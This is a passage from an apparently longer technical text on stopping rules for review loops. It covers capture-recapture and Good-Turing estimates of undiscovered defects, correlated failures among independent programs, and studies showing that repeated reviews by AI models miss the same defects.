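In the collection with 5,029 unread papers, the team would have to read about 3,200 of them without finding a relevant one before it could rule out that the unread papers included three relevant ones. In another collection, with 3,369 unread papers, the number to rule out was 13, and reading about 700 would be enough, so no single run length suits both collections.

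This test missed the target in 3.29 percent of cases and saved 15 percent of the reading. A variant that applies the same formula to papers in ranked order, as if they were a random sample, missed in 0.95 percent and saved 17 percent. The variant is conservative provided that papers near the top of the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as papers further down. Both versions repeat the calculation as screening goes on, so they have more than one opportunity to produce a pass by chance, much like a clean-run rule. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this mathematically, and they take the low miss rates as a sign that it matters little in practice.

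Later evaluations mostly agree. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections, including rules based on a run of irrelevant papers. Only the hypergeometric test reliably met its recall target, and it tended to stop late. Müller-Hansen is also an author of this comparison, so it is not fully independent, though the team has published its code. The team found that screening often reaches a plateau, where no relevant papers appear until the ranking program finds a new group of them. Most of the methods stopped during the plateau. The lull in the fourth round of Calboreanu's audit was similar.

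To find out how long a run would have been long enough, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulated screenings on five collections and measured the longest stretch of irrelevant papers between two relevant ones. In one collection it averaged 2 percent of the papers, or about 100. In another it averaged 31 percent, or about 900, and in the worst simulation it reached 61 percent. Their standard was stricter than 95 percent recall, since missing even one study counted as a failure. But they also describe a real review that stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, with over 32,000 unread. The reviewers later found relevant studies among the unread papers by following up references.

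*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025) found no consensus on when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that 57 of the 96 published reviews it examined that had excluded papers automatically did not state their stopping rule, so a reader cannot judge what those reviews may have missed.

Some researchers now question the recall target itself. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the papers already read contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this cut the reading substantially, and the conclusion was consistent with the full evidence in most cases. That is a weaker guarantee than a recall target with a stated confidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also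 considers the burden of further reading.

The hypergeometric test works because the team knows how many papers are unread and can sample them at random. The developers of a review loop have no list of undiscovered defects to sample, so they have to estimate how many remain in some other way, such as from how much the findings of separate reviewers overlap.

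## Estimating undiscovered defects from overlap

Biologists estimate how many deer live in a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and later counting how many deer in a second catch carry a mark. If most do, the first catch must have covered most of the population. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and software engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document. Each reviewer's list of defects counts as one catch.

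The method needs more detailed reviews than the clean-run calculations, which used only a flag that the artifact had some defect. Every reviewer has to list each defect separately, and somebody has to decide which entries on different lists describe the same defect.

### Two lists from one frozen version

Suppose the shop commissions a longer report on a whole year of sales and gives a frozen version to two reviewers. The first finds n1 defects, the second finds n2, and m defects are on both lists. If the second reviewer is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first did, then the first reviewer's share of the second list, m/n2, should be about the same as the first reviewer's share of all the defects. That gives

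estimated total = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects and another finds 10. If 4 are common to both, the first reviewer found 40 percent of the second's defects. The first reviewer's 12 should therefore be about 40 percent of all the defects, which makes the estimated total 30. Together the reviewers found 18 different defects (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 are left. If 8 are common to both, the estimated total is only 15, and the reviewers found 14 of them, so about 1 is left. A log that recorded only the number of defects each reviewer found would be the same in both cases.

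The formula, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, still works if one reviewer is better than the other, but it goes wrong if some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose the report has 30 defects, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 10 easy ones but only a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer lists 11 defects, and the two lists share 8.3, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 14.6 defects, which would leave about 1 undiscovered, but about 16 remain.

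Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If one reviewer reads only the script and the other reads only the prose, their lists may have nothing in common even if together they found every defect, and the formula would imply that many remain.

### Defects that only one reviewer found

According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing devised another estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next find will be new. The two lists have 22 entries in total. If we treat each entry in turn as the latest find, it is new only when its defect is not on the other list. The estimate is therefore the number of defects found exactly once, divided by the number of entries. With 4 defects in common it is 14/22, or 64 percent, and with 8 in common it is 6/22, or 27 percent.

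Those figures are too high for a third reviewer. With two lists, each entry can be compared with only one other list, so the result describes how much a second reviewer adds to a first. If 12 of 30 equally findable defects remain unfound, about 40 percent of a third reviewer's finds should be new, and if 1 of 15 remains, about 7 percent. The discrepancy shrinks with more reviewers.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses the fact that the estimate errs upwards. The paper applies the estimate to users who run into bugs, and tests it on made-up populations of bugs where the true answer is known, because real archives show that somebody filed a bug but not how many people encountered it, and the software keeps changing. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true probability averaged 27.7 percent. The average estimate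 met or exceeded the truth at every sample size, though a single estimate can still be too low.

The statistician Anne Chao turned similar counts into a lower bound on the number of undiscovered defects. Suppose first that each of two reviewers finds any defect with the same probability p. The numbers that neither, one and both of them find are then in the proportions (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². Halve the middle number and square it, and the result equals the product of the other two. So

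number neither found = (half the number found once)² / number found twice,

which gives 7²/4, or about 12, in the first case and 3²/8, or about 1, in the second. If some defects are harder to find than others, the true number can only be higher on average, since hard defects mostly end up among those that neither reviewer found. That is why the result is a lower bound. It can be a very low one: for the report with 20 hard defects, it is still about 1.

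For t reviewers, the bound becomes (t − 1)/t × f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of defects found exactly once and exactly twice. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) works through an example from crowdtesting, in which many outside testers try software at once. The example's six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, 7 found once and 2 found twice. Chao's bound gives at least 10 undiscovered bugs. The paper's own estimator, which also allows for differences in how much each batch catches, gives a total of 24 bugs, 12 of them undiscovered.

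### What happened in software inspections

Mills proposed the earliest version in 1972. Somebody plants extra defects in a program, a tester looks for defects, and the share of planted defects the tester finds serves as an estimate of the share of real defects found. In 1973 Basin introduced a version with two testers and no planted defects. It avoids an objection Musa and colleagues raised in 1984, that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. In 1992 Eick and colleagues applied the method to design inspections, where several people read a document separately before they meet. They did not know how many defects the documents really had, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did.

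Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared estimates with a known number of defects. Their data came from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals read requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. The experimenters had put back 15 to 29 defects per document that had been found during development. Six to eight people read each of eight versions. For each version, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more readers and calculated each estimator's result for each team.

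The estimates were usually too low. The table gives the median error for three of the estimators.

| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Differences between inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Differences between defects (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The *jackknife* leaves out one inspector at a time, measures how much the count of distinct defects falls, and uses that drop to estimate how many more defects further inspectors would find. Briand and colleagues considered an error of more than 20 percent too large, and no estimator met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the estimators that allowed for some defects being easier to find than others did best, and the team recommended the jackknife. Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero but were sometimes far off, and with three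 inspectors the worst estimate was 15 times the true number.

Correcting for the usual underestimate did not make small teams' estimates reliable. If estimates are typically half the true number, doubling them corrects the typical error but also doubles their scatter. On individual documents, the worst underestimates stayed too low and the milder ones became overestimates.

The method also works less well when there are few defects, which matters late in a loop. One of Chao's estimators cannot be calculated if no defect was found exactly twice. With four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects, this happened in about 20 percent of cases. The method therefore works best on a rough draft with many defects, when another round is clearly worthwhile even without an estimate.

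Other studies mostly found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had people look for 38 language errors in a text, and the standard estimate was too low. Separating the errors that many readers found from those that few found reduced the underestimate. But Runeson and Wohlin later got overestimates from inspections of C programs, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly every defect. Estimates are therefore likely to be too low, but not reliably enough to justify adjusting them upward by default.

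*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that few people had reported using any of these methods in practice. The number of inspectors required may be part of the reason. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) identifies the need for at least four inspectors as the method's main problem. There was also an easier alternative. In an earlier study that Briand and colleagues cite, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero.

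### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme extended the Good-Turing estimate to automatic testing in *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery". He compares a *fuzzer*, a program that generates large numbers of inputs and runs the software on each one, to an ecologist sampling animals. A species can be any distinction the tester chooses, such as which part of the code an input reached. The chance that the next input belongs to an unseen species is about the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far, so the tester can estimate it without knowing how many species exist.

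The same figure is an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input exposes an error when none has so far. An error would be a new species, so the chance of finding one can't exceed the chance of finding any new species. If a million inputs have produced 20 species that appeared once each, the next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a new species, so its chance of exposing an error is at most about 1 in 50,000.

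The rule of three also assumes that the inputs are independent draws, and in this example it gives a tighter limit, 3 in a million. The species count is more useful for planning. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) shows how to extrapolate it to the risk that would remain after a given number of further inputs, which helps a tester decide whether to run them. Both limits apply only to inputs like the fuzzer's, and customers may well use inputs the fuzzer rarely generates.

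A review loop could use the idea when reviewers find no defects to compare. Several reviewers of the shop's report may find no wrong numbers but still comment on its wording. If most comments appear on several reviewers' lists, another reviewer will probably find few new problems of any kind, including wrong numbers. That holds only if the reviewers were checking the numbers as well as the wording.

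### Overlap between AI reviewers

Four or ten AI reviewers cost far less than as many engineers, so the number of inspectors is no longer much of an obstacle. However, overlap between AI reviewers' defect lists may not mean the same thing as overlap between engineers' lists.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 scientific papers whose authors had admitted a total of 91 errors. They ran each of ten models eight times on every paper and found that separate runs rarely found the same errors. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten, had an 18 percent chance of finding a given error in one run and a 38 percent chance of finding it at least once in four. Newer models may do much better, since those tested all date from early 2025 or before.

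In capture-recapture, low overlap between runs means that many errors remain and that another run is likely to find some of them. But o3's runs overlapped more than they would have if every error had been equally easy to find. If each run had independently had an 18 percent chance of finding each error, four runs would have found about 56 percent of the errors, but o3's four runs found only 38 percent. The errors clearly differed in difficulty, since those runs found 63 percent of the mathematical errors and none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. An estimate from o3's own lists would leave out those 27, because it can count only errors that o3 has some chance of finding.

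Invented findings push the estimate the other way. Briand and colleagues had no false findings in their data because the experimenters in the NASA inspections knew every defect. About 15 of every 16 errors that o3 reported matched nothing on SPOT's list. Some of these could have been real errors that the papers' authors had missed, but when experts checked two of the papers closely, they found only one such case, a wrong unit.

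If two reviewers find 12 and 10 real defects with 8 in common, about 1 is left. If each list also includes five invented findings, all different, the lists have 17 and 15 entries, still with 8 in common, and the estimated total rises to 32. The reviewers have reported 24 different findings, so 8 appear to be left instead of 1, although the report is the same. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 27 to 50 percent. In one run over the 83 papers, o3 finds about 19 real errors and reports roughly 300 other things. If two such runs agreed on 8 real errors and nothing else, the estimated total would be about 12,000.

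If both reviewers invent the *same* five findings, the error is reversed. The lists then share 13 entries, and the formula estimates about 20 defects in total, with less than 1 still undiscovered. Two copies of one model could easily misread the same line in the same way, so a high overlap isn't reassuring until somebody has checked the shared findings.

The remedy is to check every finding against the artifact and count only the real ones. Matching the entries also needs care. If one reviewer writes that the sales total is wrong and another writes that the script includes refunds, a program may count one defect as two, which lowers the overlap. At NASA, two people merged the lists by hand. Son and colleagues accepted a match only if the location was right and a second model judged that both descriptions referred to the same error.

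### Why edits destroy the overlap

Overlap-based estimates don't work in an ordinary loop, where a model revises the artifact after each flag. If the first reviewer finds 12 defects and the model repairs them all, the second reviewer can't find any of those 12, so the overlap is zero whether one defect remains or fifty. If some repairs fail, the second reviewer may list those defects again, but the overlap then mostly measures how often repairs fail. Defects the revision introduced will appear only on the second list, and the formula will count them as defects the first reviewer missed.

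The fall in the counts still gives some information about the total number of defects. Calboreanu's audit found 15 defects in the first round and 8 in the second. If each round finds the same share of the remaining defects and every repair works, that share is 7 in 15 and the original total is about 32. The audit found 51 in all, but neither assumption held, because a fix did damage and the auditors read more widely in later rounds. To estimate the total from overlap, a loop has to collect several reviews of the same frozen version and start a new count after the revision.

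Calboreanu also tried the formula, in *Context Engineering* (2026), on records of professional work with AI tools. The two lists in the calculation had 0 and 12 finds, so there was no overlap and the basic formula would have divided by zero. Calboreanu used a standard correction due to Chapman:

estimated total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

This gives an estimate of 12 defects in total, which would leave none undiscovered. But if one list is empty, the correction always returns the length of the other, however many defects both reviewers missed. Calboreanu describes this and four other formal models as "post hoc interpretive lenses" that do not prove the findings. One person did all the work and also graded it, without a controlled comparison. The calculation illustrates the formula but provides no evidence that it gives the right number for AI reviews.

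### Interviewing until nothing new comes up

Social scientists who sort interview answers into themes face a similar decision. Many stop at *saturation*, when further interviews add little or nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a version proposed by Francis and colleagues that closely resembles the clean-run rule. Researchers analyse an initial set of, say, 10 interviews, then stop once 3 more have added no themes.

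Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, compare the number of new themes with the number already found. In their example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. The fifth and sixth add 7 more, or 19 percent of 37. The sixth and seventh add 4, or 11 percent, and the seventh and eighth add 1, or 3 percent. That is below the researcher's threshold of 5 percent, so the interviewing stops there.

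To see what such rules miss, Guest and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of interviews from each of three completed studies, which had 40 to 60 interviews each. Stopping after two interviews in a row below the 5 percent threshold typically captured 78 or 79 percent of the themes in two of the studies and about 63 percent in the third, whose participants came from two countries. Requiring three interviews in a row with nothing new raised this to about 90 percent in the first two studies and 76 percent in the third. Even this stricter rule therefore missed a tenth to a quarter of the themes that came up in the full study, not counting any that never came up. The most common themes tend to appear early, as easy defects do, so the loss matters less to a researcher who wants the main ideas than to a team with one wrong number in its report.

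Braun and Clarke (2021), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to the idea that a set of themes can be complete. In the kind of analysis they practise, the researcher creates themes by interpreting what people said in interviews. A fresh reading can always create more, so there is no full set of which a researcher could have found 90 percent. Researchers sometimes combine this kind of analysis with saturation thresholds. *From Wage Dissatisfaction to Union Expectations*, a study of nurses, follows Braun and Clarke's six steps of analysis and reports saturation based on Guest's thresholds.

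The same objection applies to a review without a fixed standard. If a defect is anything the next reviewer would change, the number of defects has no definite value, so overlap cannot estimate it. The shop avoids this by deciding beforehand that a defect must change a number or a conclusion. If it only asked its reviewers to suggest improvements, it could still calculate n1 × n2 / m, but the result would not estimate anything in the report.

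## Why separate reviewers miss the same defects

Multiplying odds and counting overlap both work only if reviewers miss defects independently. Developers usually try to ensure this by keeping reviewers apart. They start a fresh session of the same model, with no memory of earlier reviews, or use a different model, perhaps from another company. Either step prevents the false agreement that can arise when agents talk to each other.

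Statistical independence is a stronger condition than working separately. It requires that one reviewer's miss not change the chance that the next will miss the same defect. Two reviewers who have never communicated can easily fail it, just as students at different schools can all get the hardest exam question wrong.

### Unequal difficulty

Suppose a reviewer has a 60 percent chance of catching each defect in one half of the defects and no chance of catching any in the other half. The average detection rate is 30 percent. If every defect had a 30 percent chance of being caught, eight reviews would miss about 6 percent of defects (0.7⁸). With this reviewer, eight reviews catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so they miss about 50 percent.

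These reviews share no information. Their results are correlated only because they look for the same defect, and each miss makes it more likely that the defect is hard to catch. The chance that the next review will catch it is 30 percent before any review, 17 percent after one miss, and 8 percent after two.

Clean reviews become weaker evidence in the same way. Suppose the shop's reviewer flags half of all defective reports 60 percent of the time. The other half look sound to it, so it flags them at its false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Its average detection rate is 40 percent. If that rate applied to every defective report, eight clean reviews would reduce a 50 percent chance of a defect to 9 percent. With the two kinds of defect, the chance stays above 33 percent however many clean reviews follow, because a clean review is as likely for a defective report that looks sound as for one that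 is sound.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule at NASA. They were studying a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs,

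average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would equal the first term on the right. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts and usually more common. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent that independence predicts.

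For reviewers, let θ be the chance of missing a particular defect. In the example with an average detection rate of 30 percent, θ is 0.4 for half the defects and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.7, its square is 0.49 and the variance is 0.09, so two reviews both miss 58 percent of defects. With n reviews the rule becomes

average of θⁿ ≥ (average of θ)ⁿ,

and the two sides can move far apart as n grows, as 50 percent and 6 percent show.

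A low failure rate does not remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program fails on about 99 percent of inputs, and the average program fails on only 2 in 10,000 inputs overall. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but with the uneven difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen.

This result assumes that all the programmers come from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions written by different methods, and shows that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely. In the formula for two methods, a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of the defects in the first half and none in the second, while another does the reverse. Each misses 70 percent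 on average, but both miss the same defect only 40 percent of the time, which is better than the 49 percent that independence would give. A different model is therefore more useful than a fresh session of the same model if it tends to miss different defects, which only measurement can show.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence on programs written by people. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a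 million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

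About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, more than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete understanding of geometry, not the specification. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

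Programs that share a fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson did not rule out extra versions, since a larger number might still reach the required reliability. After supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested a single hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. A later analysis by Hatton, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites, found that several versions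 can still bring useful gains when their failures are not independent.

### Eight reviews by one model

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much repeated AI review adds when nobody edits the work in between. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Each problem had visible tests and tests hidden from the model. Dong classed a program as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and compared the 110 defective programs with 150 that passed both sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests.

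One review flagged 10.7 percent of the defective programs, and eight reviews together flagged 30.0 percent. If every review had an independent 10.7 percent chance of flagging each defective program, eight would have flagged about 60 percent. The defective programs were also hard cases, because the visible tests had already removed the obvious failures.

Dong repeated the experiment on scientific code from SciCode, a collection of research problems that scientists have divided into steps and supplied with tests. At first the instructions presented the whole problem as the task. Terra flagged 68.7 percent of the correct programs in eight reviews, sometimes because a program solved only one step of the problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to name the step as the task, and the figure fell to 36.0 percent.

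The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule to convert these rates into the factor by which to multiply the odds of a defect if no review raises a flag.

| Reviews | Defective flagged | Correct flagged | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, one by Terra | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 0.94 |
| General code, eight by Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.83 |
| Scientific code, one by Terra | 61.7% | 19.8% | 0.48 |
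| Scientific code, eight by Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% | 0.43 |

On scientific code, a single review had almost the same rates as the shop's invented reviewer. At those rates, eight clean reviews would multiply the odds of a defect by 0.003 if the reviews were independent, but the measured figure is 0.43. If the odds start even, the chance of a defect is 32 percent after one clean review and 30 percent after eight. Among programs that passed one review, the next seven flagged about 29 percent of the defective ones and 20 percent of the correct ones, so the extra reviews did little to distinguish defective programs from correct ones.

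The sample has only 81 defective programs from 30 problems, so 0.43 is a rough figure. But even the favourable ends of Dong's confidence intervals give about 0.17, far above 0.003.

Before running the general-code study, Dong decided to call the curve flat if the eighth review added less than one percentage point. Terra's eighth review added 1.93 points, so Dong reports diminishing returns and does not claim to have found a limit. The 1.93 comes from the same kind of count as the Good-Turing estimate. Seventeen defective programs were each flagged by exactly one review, and dividing 17 by the 880 reviews of defective programs gives 1.93 percent.

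Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the programs, did meet the test for a flat curve when it reviewed them. Its eighth review added 0.23 points, and by then it had flagged 19 of the 110 defective programs. Dong's software ran it at temperature 0, and its verdict varied between reviews on only 3 of the 110. Dong could not separate the effect of the temperature from that of the model. Either way, a loop that stopped because further reviews added nothing would have left 91 defective programs unflagged.

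Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, flagged only 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight reviews. This number is low partly because a program counted as flagged only if Sonnet graded a finding as serious enough to block it. If findings of any severity are counted, Sonnet flagged 59.1 percent of the defective programs and 34.0 percent of the correct ones.

### What none of the reviews flagged

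Adding other models caught more defects but also flagged more correct programs. Dong pooled eight reviews by Terra, eight by Haiku and four by GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model. Together they flagged 48.2 percent of the defective programs and 36.0 percent of the correct ones. If all twenty reviews of a program are clean, that lowers the odds of a defect by only 19 percent.

Changing Terra's instructions had a larger effect. Dong added one sentence telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover, and eight reviews then flagged 60.9 percent of the defective programs and 36.7 percent of the correct ones. At about the same false alarm rate, Terra with the extra sentence flagged more defective programs than three models without it. Whether the extra flags led to better code is less clear. In a related comparison, programs revised once after a review with the sentence passed the hidden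 tests 5.4 percentage points more often, but the confidence interval included zero.

The twenty pooled reviews did not flag 57 of the 110 defective programs. Dong then expanded the pool to forty reviews from six model setups, including Terra with the added sentence, and 32 programs remained unflagged. Some of those may have been missed by chance. A program that each review has a 5 percent chance of flagging will go unflagged in twenty reviews 36 percent of the time.

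For many of the others, the cause may be an incomplete specification. Two models rated the 57 programs and agreed that in 44 cases the written problem did not determine which answer the hidden test expected. A reviewing model can hardly find a violation of an unwritten rule, and a second model has no better access to that rule than the first.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. At least one review flagged 43 of the 68 defective programs that both raters considered unsettled in this way. An earlier classification had attributed most of the 57 to untested inputs, and the result reversed after Dong changed the question, the categories and the raters. Another model, given a somewhat different question, classified 38 of the 57 as unsettled, but it gave the same answer again on only 7 of 11 repeated cases.

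Dong also tried adding the missing rule. For 32 of the never-flagged programs, a model saw the inputs on which the program failed and then wrote a rule into the problem. Reviewers had identified none of these faults before. With the new rule, they identified the fault in all 9 cases where the rule did not contradict the hidden tests, and in none of the 23 where it did. The 9 successes came from only five problems, which is too few to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level.

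Some flags on supposedly clean work turned out to be right. In a study of scientific results, Dong prepared 74 short reports without deliberate faults, and Terra flagged 12. Eight of the 12 flags identified real mistakes Dong had made in building the reports, such as a statement that the program had used inputs from a file when it had not. The other four rested on wrong calculations or a syntax error that did not exist. Measured false-alarm rates may therefore be too high, though a check on general code gave weaker evidence of this. Of 20 flagged programs that had passed every test, only two disagreed with the reference solution on an input the reviewer had named. Nine agreed with it, and the findings on the other nine gave no input that Dong could test.

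Dong is the sole author, and an AI agent running on Claude models designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. Models made every rating, including the judgments about unsettled specifications. The main counts of flagged programs are more reliable because they rely on test programs to identify defective code. But SciCode contains errors, so some of the programs in the defective group may be correct. The studies also used only short programs written by one model.

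### A fresh session or a different model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reviewer: a second session of the model that wrote the code, and a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final program, which could be the original. In the table, "fixed" means that a failing program passed after the review, and "broken" means that a passing program failed.

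| Writer | Reviewer | Final pass rate | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |

A fresh session of GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can often correct its own mistakes when reviewing them. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33. Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's ten failures. Changing the reviewer's model had the largest effect on how many correct programs the reviewer broke. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, while Claude broke 3.

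Claude's success on GPT-5.5's work may reflect its greater programming skill more than a difference in blind spots. Xiang and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the effect of the models' order from that of the gap in their ability. The reviewer also had to submit a complete program every time, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. The study measured the final program, so it does not show how many defects the reviewers noticed but failed to repair.

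Two different models found more errors than two reviews by the same model in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). One review from each of two models found 85 of 150 known errors between them, compared with 64 for two reviews by one model. Other runs gave 67 to 85 for mixed pairs and 45 to 64 for reviews by the same model, so the size of the advantage depends on which runs are compared. The mixed pair's reviews were still not independent, because both models found 35 of the errors, whereas independent reviewers that each found as many errors would be expected to share at most 24.

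### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions or grade other models' answers. These tasks differ from looking for defects, but they let researchers compare many more models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models the same 1,000 items to classify. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The study turns the average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

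n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher figure, 3.51 for a panel of ten, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

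Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that two with no publicly known link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The study also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so two strong reviewers may miss fewer defects than two weak ones but be more likely to miss the same ones.

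*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and forecasters can't check their answers the way a reviewer can check a line of code.

Shared mistakes are particularly harmful to majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A review loop could benefit from a single correct reviewer if any one flag is enough to stop the work from passing, but it would then also have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

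*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code review samples. In 19 samples none of the models found anything, and in 55 all five found something. Models did much better on code that describes computer hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on such code, and eleven missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs. When models miss so few bugs, it matters less that their misses are correlated. All twelve failed on only one module, because its specification did not match the reference design, the same kind of problem that Dong's raters reported.

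### A different kind of check

If reviewers miss the same defects because those defects are hard to detect, the most useful second reviewer is one with different weaknesses. An ordinary program can sometimes fill this role better than another language model. In Dong's study of scientific results, a program checked whether every number in a report matched its source file and run log. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written the same wrong number everywhere. Terra flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code.

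Dong then planted faults in 140 small tables of data. A checking program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92, and Terra flagged 65. That left 28 tables that neither flagged, close to the 26 that those totals would predict if the two checks were independent. The program was better at checking rules such as "no negative values", while Terra could detect that a column contained mixed units. The 28 missed tables included all 20 in which Dong had shuffled some of the values to be predicted among the rows. Two very different checks can therefore be nearly independent on average and still both miss every example of one kind of fault.

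Human reviewers may also catch defects that AI reviewers miss. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents reported with those that human maintainers had fixed, and found that the agents tend to report different ones. That is a reason to use both, although maintainers may have left some bugs unfixed because they did not consider them worth fixing.

Dong's project shows how a fault can survive many rounds of review. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each of the project's reports, and the agent revised each one until Astra approved it, which took between 3 and 21 rounds. One report passed in the sixth round. The agent later resubmitted the same text with a prompt that asked Astra to do its own calculations before looking at the claims. Astra returned six substantive findings that the earlier rounds had missed, including a count of 71 that should have been 67. The new prompt may not be why Astra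 found them, since it still pointed to files containing the claimed results, and Dong ran no extra round with the old prompt for comparison.

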